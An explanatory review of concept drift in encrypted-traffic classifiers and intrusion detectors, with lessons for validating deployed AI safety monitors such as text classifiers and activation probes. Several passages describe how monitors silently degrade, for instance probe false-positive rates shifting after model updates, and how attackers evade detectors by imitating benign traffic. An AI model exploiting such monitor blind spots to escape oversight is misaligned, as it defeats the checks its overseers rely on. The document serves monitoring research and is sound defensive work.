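# Concept drift and scarce labels in encrypted-traffic classifiers, and what they imply for checking deployed AI monitors

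## What do traffic classifiers and AI monitors do, and what is drift?

A traffic classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts which online service a network connection belongs to, or whether the connection is benign or part of an attack. It does this without reading the connection's content, which is encrypted. Network operators use these models to enforce usage policies, prioritise traffic and catch intruders. An AI monitor similarly uses an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) to flag harmful or unwanted behaviour.

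Traffic classifiers and AI monitors both learn from past data, and the data they receive later is different. Services update their software, attackers change their methods, and users make new kinds of requests to chatbots. This change is called drift. It is hard to detect from a classifier's outputs alone, because the classifier returns an answer for every input, even when the answer is wrong. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until true labels arrive, and that in production safety systems these labels typically do not arrive in real time. Network researchers have studied drift extensively, but the research on AI monitors is newer and much more limited.

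### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. According to Google figures cited in *SoK*, a survey of encrypted-traffic classifiers (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), more than 93% of pages loaded in Chrome in October 2024 were encrypted this way.

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. The client sends a ClientHello message, the server answers with a ServerHello, and the current version, TLS 1.3, encrypts every handshake message after that. Encryption hides the content, but TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits" (Rescorla, 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*), and anyone on the path can also record each packet's timing and direction. This information reveals the most when there are few possible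 messages to tell apart, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue. Applications can pad their data with filler to obscure the lengths, but Rescorla expects robust defences to add delay and traffic.

The ClientHello normally also carries, in plain text, the name of the site the client is connecting to. Many traffic datasets get their labels from this field, the Server Name Indication (SNI). *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies an extension that encrypts it. Even then, an observer can see the server's IP address and, unless the client encrypts them too, the client's DNS queries (the lookups that turn a site's name into an address). But many servers host several sites at one address, and Rescorla and colleagues note that the SNI is then the main explicit clue to which site the client is visiting.

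Some classifiers take the encrypted bytes themselves as input, on the theory that imperfect ciphers leave patterns in them. But Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that under TLS 1.3, a model can learn nothing from a piece of ciphertext except its length.

### From flow to prediction

Traffic classifiers usually analyze flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, though some papers use the word for one direction only and call the two-way exchange a session. For *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option*, Luxemburk and Čejka (2022) recorded two weeks of traffic at the edge of the Czech national research network, which has about half a million users. For each of the first 30 packets in a flow, their software stored the size, the direction (+1 or −1) and the time since the previous packet. It also stored the flow's duration, the total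 bytes and packets sent each way, and the number of times the direction changed. Half of the flows had 13 packets or fewer, so they padded sequences shorter than 30 packets with zeros.

A neural network then processes the packet sequence in one set of layers and the totals in another, merges the results, and produces a score for each of 191 services. A final step converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the service with the largest share is the prediction. The training labels came from the SNI, which was not part of the network's input.

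A model like this cannot correctly label traffic from a service outside its list. Luxemburk and Čejka therefore added a reject option. The system computes a novelty score for each flow and labels the flow "unknown" if the score exceeds a threshold.

Supervised intrusion detection works in much the same way, with different labels. The model learns from examples of benign flows and attacks, and what it learns about attacks is limited to those examples. Anomaly detection uses no attack examples. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, by Han, Wang and colleagues, describes a common design in which a network learns to compress normal traffic and reconstruct it. The network reconstructs traffic poorly when it is unlike anything in training, and the system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold.

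Han and colleagues call this design "immune" to drift in attacks because it was never trained on them. That seems a little strong, since an attacker who learns to imitate normal traffic will still get a low error score. As they acknowledge, the detector also cannot distinguish harmless changes from intrusions when normal behaviour shifts, for example after a software patch or the arrival of new devices.

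### Two kinds of AI monitor

The most familiar kind of AI monitor is a text classifier, often a small language model, that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one with open weights in two sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It reports average F1 scores (defined below) of 90.9 and 92.1 across seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. Both sizes do worst on a set of toxic conversations where harmless and abusive phrasing overlap.

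An activation probe reads the model's internal state instead. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses a typical one. A prompt x passes through a language model, and at some chosen layer the researcher takes the vector of activations φ(x) at the prompt's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

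score(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. As a guardrail, the probe flags a prompt whose score reaches a threshold. Probes began as a way to find out what information a model's internal states contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and researchers later turned them into monitors. They are attractive because they add very little computation, since the language model has already computed φ(x).

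A text classifier is fairly easy to move from one language model to another, but a probe depends on one particular version of one model, because changing the model's weights can change φ(x) for the same prompt. A probe's input distribution can therefore shift even when users' behavior stays the same.

### What "validated" means

Validating a classifier means measuring its error rates on a labelled sample from a stated distribution, and the result describes that distribution. Luxemburk and Čejka trained a classifier on the first week of their recording and tested it on the second, where it identified the correct service for 97.04% of flows. That figure covers 191 services on one Czech network during a week in October 2021.

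*ExpGuard* (2026), which tests moderation tools on prompts about finance, medicine and law, shows how far results can fail to carry over. OpenAI's Moderation API, an established tool, has F1 scores between roughly 10% and 84% on existing public benchmarks but 0.5% on these specialist prompts. Part of that gap may come from a disagreement over what counts as harmful, but whatever the cause, an operator who relied on the better public scores would be badly misled.

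Sometimes the stated distribution is wrong. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked the public datasets that researchers use to test encrypted-traffic classifiers and found that 98.9% of the sessions in one popular dataset, ISCXVPN2016, were unencrypted.

Sample size is another limit. Duan builds each probe's dataset from at most 1,000 prompts, half of them positive where possible, and holds back 30% for testing. That leaves about 150 negative test prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means only one or two prompts were wrongly flagged. The even split also differs from most deployments, where harmful cases are rare.

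### The measures, and why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 100,000 flows cross a network and 100 of them are attacks. The prevalence π, the share of cases that are truly attacks, is 0.1%. An invented but plausible classifier does this:

| | Raises an alarm | Stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Benign | 999 (false positives, FP) | 98,901 (true negatives, TN) | 99,900 |

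The standard measures follow from the four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / total = 99.0%.
- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP) = 8.3%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 15%.
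- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign flows correctly passed: (90% + 99%) / 2 = 94.5%.

Now take a program that never raises an alarm. It misses all 100 attacks, and its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than that of the working classifier. With a rare class, accuracy mostly measures how rare the class is. Balanced accuracy exposes the silent program, which scores 50%, but it flatters the working one, since 94.5% gives no hint that eleven alarms in twelve are false. Analysts who have to read those alarms care about precision, which depends on prevalence:

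precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

When a classifier has many classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare service counts as much as a common one. Luxemburk and Čejka's network has a macro F1 of 94.20%, almost three points below its accuracy, because it does worse on services with few flows.

All of these numbers are calculated at a fixed threshold, but AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also written AUROC), is not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Operators can only use thresholds that produce few false alarms, so Luxemburk and Čejka compute the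 area only up to a false-positive rate of 10%.

AUC can hold steady while a deployed system gets worse, because AUC doesn't depend on the system's threshold. Luxemburk and Čejka set their novelty threshold to reject 5% of flows from known services, and one week later it was rejecting about 6.5%, a shift that may not change AUC. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that after routine updates to the underlying model, the false-positive rate of activation probes at the old threshold moves while their AUC changes little.

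### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be an input (the features of a flow, a prompt, a vector of activations) and y its true label. The joint distribution of the two splits into a pair of factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given input.

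In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), does not. For example, a hospital might install equipment that sends short, regular bursts of data that were previously rare on its network. The bursts are benign and would have been benign a year earlier. The same kind of shift occurs for an AI monitor when a chatbot's users begin to mix two languages in one prompt while the rules on what is harmful stay the same.

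Han and colleagues hold that a change in P(x) alone does not reduce a model's performance. As a general claim this fails. The error rate of a frozen model, one left unchanged after training, is an average over inputs:

error rate = Σ P(x) · P(model is wrong | x)

Under covariate shift, the model's chance of error on each input stays the same, but the mix of inputs changes. Its average error rate rises if more of the traffic is of kinds it always handled poorly, and falls if more is of kinds it handles well. In the second case, an alarm about changed inputs would be a nuisance.

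In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input should now get a different label, even if P(x) does not change. For example, a remote-desktop session from outside is benign while a company lets staff work from home, but a flow with the same sizes and timings is a violation once the company withdraws permission. The same shift affects a text monitor when an innocent word becomes slang for a drug, or when the operator rewrites its usage policy.

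A change in prevalence is a change in π. For example, if a botnet campaign raises attacks from 0.1% to 5% of flows while recall and the false-positive rate stay as in the table, precision rises from 8.3% to 83% and F1 from 15% to 86%, although the classifier has not improved. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulates a campaign against a safety classifier by steadily increasing one family of items to a rate of 30%.

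Prevalence fits awkwardly into the two factors. Write p₁(x) for the distribution of inputs among attacks and p₀(x) for the distribution among benign cases. By Bayes' rule,

P(y = attack | x) = π · p₁(x) / (π · p₁(x) + (1 − π) · p₀(x))

If a flow pattern is ten times as common among attacks as among benign traffic, a flow with that pattern has a 1% chance of being an attack when prevalence is 0.1%, and a 34% chance when prevalence is 5%. So a change in π alone generally changes both P(x) and P(y|x), even though attacks and benign flows each look the same as before. P(y|x) stays fixed only where the features separate the two classes completely. Real campaigns tend to change what attacks look like as well as how many there are. In Leong's test streams, mostly harmful prompts follow a benign reference sample, so the wording and the class composition also change together.

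Security papers often call all of this "concept drift". Han and colleagues define the term as any change in P(x, y), and call a change in P(x) "virtual" and a change in P(y|x) "actual". *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data*, a 2021 industry report from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, uses the term just as broadly but calls the two changes "feature drift" and "real concept drift". When a paper reports that it has detected concept drift, it is therefore worth checking what its method measured. Han and colleagues say that actual shift ages a model, but they consider it intractable to observe directly, so their detector tests for a change in the distribution of the model's outputs.

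## How do traffic classifiers go stale?

A traffic classifier can lose accuracy when online services, flow-recording equipment or attackers change, or when an operator moves the classifier to a different network. Most studies of decay compare scores on old and new data, and often more than one of these things changed in between. The longest records come from service identification, where labels are easy to get from the SNI. Intrusion-detection records are shorter, and researchers staged most of the attacks in them.

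### A year on the Czech research network

CESNET, which runs the Czech national research network, recorded TLS flows on its backbone through almost all of 2022 and published them as CESNET-TLS-Year22, a dataset covering about 180 web services. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to follow two copies of one classifier through the year. The classifier is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs are the sizes, directions and timings of a flow's first packets.

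Both copies of the classifier trained on the first week of data, and one was then frozen. For the other, a drift detector compared new flows with the training set. Whenever it raised an alarm, the new flows replaced the oldest ones in the training set and the model was retrained. The frozen copy had a mean F1 of 0.546 over the year. The updated copy was retrained 33 times and had a mean F1 of 0.857, but it had correct labels for all its training data, which many operators would not have.

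Most of the difference probably comes from changes in the network's monitoring infrastructure, rather than from how quickly services change. The frozen copy's F1 dropped sharply in March, which Soukup and colleagues attribute to the infrastructure changes, and it stayed low for the rest of the year. About ten of the twelve months in the frozen copy's average therefore came after those changes, so we can't tell from the record how the same model would have done without them.

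### When the equipment changes

A traffic classifier receives features computed by a flow exporter, a program that groups packets into flows. As Jančička (2024) explains in *Concept drift and model degradation in network traffic classification*, the exporter closes a flow when the connection ends, when the gap between two packets exceeds a limit, or when the flow reaches a maximum duration. If an engineer changes either limit, the same connection can produce features that no longer match the patterns the classifier learned, even though the services and their users behave as before.

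Soukup and colleagues don't specify what changed in March, but Jančička gives some independent evidence of a change. Two features, the spread of packet lengths within a flow and the longest pause between packets in the forward direction, had followed a regular weekly pattern since January. In early March the size of their weekly swings changed abruptly. Jančička also compared each day's flows with those from the same weekday one week earlier and found strong differences for seven days in a row. A lasting change would produce this result, because from the eighth day onward both days in the comparison come after it. However, consecutive days did not differ enough to trigger the same test, so the change may not have happened in a single step.

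The March change affected most services at once, but drift over the rest of the year was much less even. Soukup and colleagues tested each service separately and found drift at least once in 83 of 159. (Their counts are inconsistent, and elsewhere in the paper the services add up to 191.) When they excluded the 28 services with more than nine alarms each, the updated copy's mean F1 rose to 0.91, with 53 retrainings, while the frozen copy still became inaccurate after March. Some of that rise may come from removing services that were already hard to identify. If nearly every class shifts in the same week, an operator could sensibly check the recording equipment first.

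### When services change

After March, the updated copy still needed retraining every few months. The features behind these alarms were mainly the sizes of the first and fourth packets and the direction of the fourth. Soukup and colleagues link them to certificates, the files servers use to prove their identity at the start of a TLS connection. Services replace their certificates regularly, and a longer or shorter certificate changes the sizes of early packets because encryption does not hide length. If the new certificate also takes up more or fewer packets, the fourth packet may travel in the opposite direction.

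This explanation is plausible, and Soukup and colleagues cite a study of QUIC, a newer encrypted protocol, that found the same link. But they infer the explanation from which features changed, without matching alarms to particular certificates.

*MFWDD*, an earlier paper by Jančička, Soukup and colleagues from the same group, also found recurring drift in the fourth packet. It compared packet-by-packet features with statistics that summarise the whole flow. The model that used the summary statistics needed fewer retrainings, but its F1 was usually lower. The early packets seem to be both informative and unstable because they carry details specific to one service's servers.

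Some of the decay happened without a visible change in the inputs. Between May and July, and several other times that year, the updated copy's F1 fell while the drift score barely changed. At the end of the year the traffic changed gradually, and the model had to be retrained several times in a row. A model retrained midway through such a change learns a mixture of old and new traffic that is soon out of date.

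A poor choice of training data can also make a classifier appear to decay. Jančička trained one model on a single day, Saturday 1 January 2022, which was also a public holiday, so the training data included no weekday traffic. The model's F1 fell from 0.92 on the first test day to around 0.7 within a few working days. When Soukup and colleagues trained on a full week, weekends still shifted the features, sometimes almost enough to trigger an alarm, but had little effect on F1.

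Classifiers may well go stale within two weeks at certain moments, such as when an important service renews its certificates, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. Both CESNET papers warn that current models lose a significant amount of precision in "a week or two". Yet on the same network, Luxemburk and Čejka's classifier still identified 97% of flows correctly in the week after its training data ended.

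### Two years on a mobile network

*Deep learning for encrypted traffic classification in the face of data drift* (Malekghaini, Akbari and colleagues, 2023) uses a second dataset, which covers a longer period with far fewer recordings. It has five recordings of traffic on a major internet provider's mobile network, each one to two hours long, from July 2019, September 2020, and April, May and June 2021. The paper's neural network sorts flows into eight kinds of service, such as chat, mail and streaming. One part of the network uses bytes from the TLS handshake, and another uses the sizes, directions and timings of packets.

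The network was trained on July 2019 traffic and correctly identified 94.5% of held-out flows from that recording. On the September 2020 recording its accuracy was 35.7 percentage points lower, and by June 2021 it was 41.1 points lower. Most of the loss had occurred by September 2020, but the 14-month gap between the first two recordings means the results can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly.

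Malekghaini and colleagues conclude that packet sizes and timings make a classifier more robust than handshake bytes do. Over the two years to June 2021, the handshake part alone fell 42.7 points, from 94.8% to about 52%. The part that uses sizes and timings fell less, by 34.6 points, but it started at 86.3% and also ended at about 52%, so the handshake bytes had lost their advantage but were not the worse choice.

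In another experiment, Malekghaini and colleagues always tested on June 2021 and varied the age of the training data, cutting every training set to the same size. The table gives the fall in accuracy for the handshake part, first with the eight kinds of service as classes and then with 19 individual applications:

| Training data | Age in June 2021 | Fall, 8 services | Fall, 19 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
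| July 2019 | 23 months | 43.9 points | 40.5 points |
| September 2020 | 9 months | 26.1 points | 26.0 points |
| April 2021 | 2 months | 10.3 points | 6.5 points |
| May 2021 | 1 month | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |

Older training data gave worse results each time. A second neural network, which takes raw bytes from the first six packets, did not follow this pattern. In telling the 19 applications apart, it lost 13.2 points after one month but only 10.2 after two. Each month had only one short recording, so differences of this size may reflect the hour of recording as much as the passage of time.

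Part of these falls may also come from the newer traffic being harder to classify, even for a fresh model. *Data Drift in DL*, an earlier paper by the same group (Malekghaini, Akbari and colleagues), has figures that separate the two effects. The handshake part was 85.8% accurate when trained and tested on June 2021 traffic, while the two-year-old version was about 52% accurate on that traffic. So roughly 34 of the 43 points lost come from the model's age, and the other nine come from harder traffic or from the smaller June 2021 dataset.

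Malekghaini and colleagues suspect that the 2019 traffic was easier to classify because of SPDY, an older web protocol that leaked more information than its successor, HTTP/2. Even when they cut the datasets to equal sizes, the 2019 handshakes remained 8 to 10 points easier to classify. Only the July 2019 recording contains flows openly marked as SPDY, but between 62% and 77% of flows in the recordings aren't marked with any such protocol, so it is unclear how much of the difference SPDY explains.

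The losses were again very uneven. After two years, the handshake part identified only 22% of streaming flows and 16% of download flows, and it labelled about half of each as ordinary web traffic, the most common class in its training data. Accuracy fell much less for search, social media and web flows. The handshake part identified none of the WhatsApp flows, so an overall accuracy of about 50% could hide a complete failure to recognise one popular application.

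Time itself may matter less than the software updates that come with it. Malekghaini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues identified smartphone apps, varying the date, the device and the app version separately. Six months alone had the smallest effect. With new devices and new app versions, accuracy fell from about 70% to 19%. Accuracy can also fall quickly in website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to work out which site a user of the anonymity network Tor is visiting. Malekghaini and colleagues describe one such study of 100 websites, in which accuracy fell from around 80% to below 50% in under ten days and to almost zero within 90. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy unless the operator also knows how often the apps or sites it identifies change.

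### When the network changes

All the comparisons so far stay on one network and change the date. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the date the same and changes the network. It uses TLS traffic that two teams happened to record in different countries in October 2021. One recording is the Czech dataset that Luxemburk and Čejka used, and the other comes from the telecom company Orange.

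Akbari and colleagues made the two datasets as alike as they could. They applied the Czech labelling rules to the Orange traffic and kept the 25 services that were frequent in both datasets. They also reduced each flow to the sizes, directions and timings of its first 30 non-empty packets. Then they trained several models on Czech traffic and tested them on both networks.

An XGBoost model trained on Czech traffic identified 93% of flows correctly on the Czech network and 23% on the Orange network. The best classifier tested reached 35% on Orange. Guessing at random among 25 equally common services would give 4%, so some of what the models learned carried over, but not nearly enough to make them usable. Training on Orange traffic and testing on Czech traffic instead raised cross-network accuracy by at most five points.

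Two comparisons help to separate the effect of changing networks from the effect of time. The Czech training data came from the first three days of a two-week recording and the test data from the last three, and this gap barely reduced accuracy. Akbari and colleagues also had an Orange recording from June 2021, four months away from the Czech one. The XGBoost model's accuracy on it was 22%, practically the same as in October, so a few months more or less made no visible difference once the network had changed.

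"Place" still covers several causes. The two networks have different users and devices, and a large service may answer them from different servers. The teams also recorded their traffic with different tools. For example, the two datasets had different time limits for ending a flow, which is partly why Akbari and colleagues capped all pauses at five seconds. Some of the 70-point fall may therefore be an equipment effect like those seen in March 2022. But the fall certainly isn't due to ageing, which matters when interpreting comparisons between datasets from different years.

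### Two successive years of intrusion data

In one such comparison, from *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on CIC-IDS 2017, a widely used dataset of staged attacks. When they tested it on the 2018 edition, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.61. They present this drop as drift from one year to the next, with largely the same types of attack.

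But the two editions come from different test networks. The 2017 network had 4 attacking and 10 victim computers, and the 2018 network had 10 attacking and 420 victim computers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their setup combines a change of network with the passage of time. Classifiers transfer badly even between networks recorded in the same month, so the year between the editions may have contributed very little.

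They also tested a classifier on UGR'16, a dataset of traffic from a Spanish internet provider with labelled attacks. The classifier was trained on July data and had an F1 of 0.96, which fell to 0.687 in August. Both months came from the same network, so this is better evidence that an intrusion detector can get worse within weeks, though it covers only one pair of months.

The results for individual attacks are more informative than the totals. The table covers seven of the ten attack types. "Distance" measures how far the attack's feature distribution moved between the two editions, on a scale where the shift in benign traffic is 1. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on 2018 data.

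| Attack | Flows in 2017 sample | Distance | F1 in 2018, frozen | F1 in 2018, trained on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowloris (denial of service) | 5,796 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| SSH password guessing | 5,897 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Hulk (denial of service) | 12,131 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| FTP password guessing | 7,935 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
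| Distributed denial of service | 11,555 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The frozen classifier kept most of its ability to recognise some attacks and lost it entirely for others. GoldenEye, a denial-of-service attack that is not in the table, fell in between, with an F1 of 0.39. How far an attack's traffic moved does not predict whether the classifier still recognised it. FTP password guessing moved least, yet the classifier stopped recognising it completely, while Slowloris moved four times as far and was still recognised. The loss seems to depend on whether a shift carries flows across the classifier's decision boundary, which a small shift in the wrong direction can do.

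A low score isn't always caused by staleness, as the infiltration row shows. The 2017 sample contained only 36 infiltration flows, so the classifier had hardly any to learn from, and even training on 2018 data brought F1 for infiltration to just 0.34. Overall, training on 2018 data raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.93. That gain is roughly the most that retraining could recover, and it assumes a large supply of labels from the new network.

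### New attacks, new tools and imitation

Ordinary services change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, but attackers have a motive to make it fail. They can use a type of attack absent from the training data, carry out a familiar type with different tools, or make their traffic resemble benign traffic.

The effect of new types is easiest to measure by splitting one dataset in several ways. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) does this with the 2018 CIC data, which contain benign traffic and 14 types of attack recorded over ten days. It trains three kinds of model on 60% of the flows and tests them on the other 40%, with three ways of choosing which flows go where:

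- A random split ignores time. Macro F1 is about 0.8 for all three models.
- A split within each class trains on the earliest 60% of that class and tests on the latest 40%. Macro F1 is again about 0.8.
- A single cut in time trains on everything before a certain moment and tests on everything after it. Macro F1 is about 0.02.

In the last case, seven types of attack occur only after the cut, and the models' recall on each is zero, partly because these types are not on the models' list of classes. The models may still have flagged some of these flows as other attacks, which this recall doesn't measure. The models wrongly flagged very few benign flows (about 0.1% for one model), so an operator watching the false alarm rate would not have noticed anything wrong.

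A random split hides this failure because it puts examples of every attack into the training set. Most published scores for intrusion detectors come from random splits, so they measure how well a model recognises attacks it has trained on. The second split suggests that time alone does no harm, but I would not extend that beyond this dataset.

The attacks in the dataset ran on particular days, so the "later" flows of an attack may have been recorded only hours after the training flows. Tests of service identification have the same weakness. Malekghaini and colleagues measured 94.5% for July 2019 on held-out flows from the same short recording, so the later drop could not be predicted from that figure.

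In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen classifier with one that they replaced after every retraining. They ran thirteen replays of traffic in its original order, using three public intrusion datasets, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. The updated classifier never did worse overall than the frozen one. They caution that this doesn't rule out harmful updates in deployment, and such updates did occur in some of their artificial streams.

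The effect of changed tools is harder to isolate. In the 2017 CIC data, distributed denial-of-service attacks flood a server with web requests, and the 2018 edition adds floods of UDP packets, a simpler kind of message. Gupta and colleagues attribute their classifier's F1 of zero on this class to the UDP floods. But a score of zero means the classifier missed the web-request floods too, so the different network or a different flooding program must also have contributed.

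*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports a similar test, in which a model that had learned to separate benign traffic from denial-of-service floods in the 2018 data did slightly worse than chance on a 2019 dataset. The same label covered different traffic in the two years. Many of the 2019 floods work by reflection, in which the attacker tricks other servers into sending their replies to the victim. Of the 45 features that the datasets share, 36 had shifted severely by a common rule of thumb.

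### Which new attacks go unnoticed?

A classifier can still detect some attacks that it was not trained on. Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, left one family of attacks out of the training data and then tested the classifier on that family. Performance fell substantially for the family that was hardest to separate from benign traffic. This difficulty mattered more than how much a family differed from the other attacks.

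This result makes sense because a supervised classifier learns a boundary between benign flows and known attacks. It may still classify a strange-looking new attack as an attack, because the new attack differs from benign traffic in some of the same ways as older ones. But it will classify an attack that closely resembles benign traffic as benign. The result rests on very few families, so it is suggestive at best.

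A classifier's confidence gives little warning that it has gone stale. Alalawi measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, on two datasets. On NSL-KDD, whose official test set includes attack types missing from its training set, the error rose from at most 0.007 to between 0.17 and 0.21, and the classifiers confidently labelled unfamiliar attacks as normal. On UNSW-NB15, which has the same attack categories in both sets, the error stayed between 0.025 and 0.068. A second model could easily tell training records from test records on both datasets, so both had shifted measurably, but only the one with new attacks had a serious problem.

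Alalawi's result also suggests why imitation should work so well for attackers. By adjusting packet sizes and timings to match benign traffic, an attacker moves toward the region where classifiers miss new attacks. None of these datasets can show how far attackers would get, because the attacks were recorded before the classifiers were trained and so could not adapt to them. The measured losses may therefore understate what a determined attacker could cause.

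### Errors in the benchmarks

The intrusion datasets have flaws that can distort these results in either direction. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite published reports of faulty labels and traffic-generation artefacts in CICIDS2017, overlapping classes in UNSW-NB15, and heavy duplication across intrusion benchmarks. They also found that, in their own earlier experiments, no row appeared in both the training and evaluation data, but different rows with identical features did. When they repeated their main experiments without this overlap, some of their conclusions about the best update policy became weaker.

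Duplicates raise the score on the original data, because a model can succeed by memorising, so they exaggerate the later fall. This may partly explain an F1 of 0.99 on CIC-IDS 2017. Wrong labels in the newer data also exaggerate decay, because correct predictions then count as errors. But if the same labelling mistake appears in both periods, a model can learn it and appear more stable than it is.

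Models can also learn shortcuts, which are features of a recording that predict the label only by accident. Akbari and colleagues review work that found shortcuts in the CIC datasets, and describe a later team that had to collect its malware traffic three more times before it was satisfied that none remained. Akbari and colleagues also found a related problem when they tested a classifier designed for Tor traffic. It was 98% accurate on the dataset from its original paper but 71% accurate on Orange traffic. Much of its success depended on very long recordings of each connection. When they cut its input to 50 packets, its accuracy fell to 64% even on the original dataset.

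*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* points out that the 2018 CIC files contain dates with the day first and the month second. Software that assumes the opposite order compresses the ten days of recording into two, which ruins any split by time.

The Czech and Orange recordings come from real users, so they avoid the problems of staged traffic, but their labels only name services and can't be used to test attack detection. UGR'16 has labelled attacks in a real provider's traffic, which is closer to what an intrusion detector would face. Gupta and colleagues measured decay in that dataset over a single month.

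## How can drift be detected without labels?

A label-free detector compares recent data with data from when the operator validated the classifier, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a chosen amount. The data can be input features, activations or the classifier's scores. An alarm means the data have changed, which may or may not have made the classifier less accurate.

Some of the best-known drift detectors need labels because they track the classifier's errors. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes two of them. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p after t predictions and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t), and stores p_min and s_min, their values when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning once p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. ADWIN (adaptive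 windowing) keeps a window of recent results. When two sufficiently long parts of the window have clearly different averages, it signals drift and shortens the window.

ADWIN usually tracks errors, but it can run on any series of numbers. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, by Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, describes a label-free variant called ADWIN-U that replaces the errors with a summary of each batch of inputs, such as the mean or variance of its features.

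### Choosing the windows

Most label-free methods need a reference window, a recent window and a threshold. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the choice of windows partly determines what looks like drift. Small windows let a detector react quickly, while large ones give steadier results and suit slow changes. In one of their examples, the average of a measurement climbs steadily from 0 to 10, but a detector that compares the first half of the period with the second finds a difference of only about 5.

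To check whether current traffic still resembles the data a classifier was validated on, an operator should keep the reference window fixed to the validated period. A detector that compares each day with the day before can miss a slow change because no single step is large. This may have happened on the Czech network in March 2022.

### Testing one feature at a time

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a standard way to compare one feature, or one series of scores, across two windows. For any value x, let F_ref(x) be the share of the reference window at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share in the recent window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

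D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

With n observations in one window and m in the other, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when

D > 1.358 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

The 5% is the chance of an alarm when both windows come from the same distribution.

For example, an operator might compare 1,000 scores from validation with 1,000 scores from today. The critical value is then 1.358 · √(2,000/1,000,000), or about 0.061. If 73% of the validation scores were below 0.5 and 80% of today's are, the gap at 0.5 is 0.07 and the test raises an alarm. The increase in low scores could mean that there are fewer attacks or that the classifier has begun to miss them, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

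The critical value depends heavily on window size. With 100 scores per window, the gap has to exceed 0.19, but with 100,000, a gap of 0.006 is enough. Large networks can easily fill windows of that size, so a statistically significant change may be too small to matter. The formula also assumes independent observations. A thousand flows from a few busy devices carry less information than a thousand unrelated flows, so the true false-alarm rate can be well above 5%.

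Even large differences may be too common to be useful as alarms. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) uses the KS test to compare two successive years of traffic statistics for 3,541 network entities, such as institutions. The number of flows changed significantly for 82.6% of them. The packets' average "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, changed significantly for 63.8%. The median KS statistic for the number of flows was 0.25, so many of these changes were substantial.

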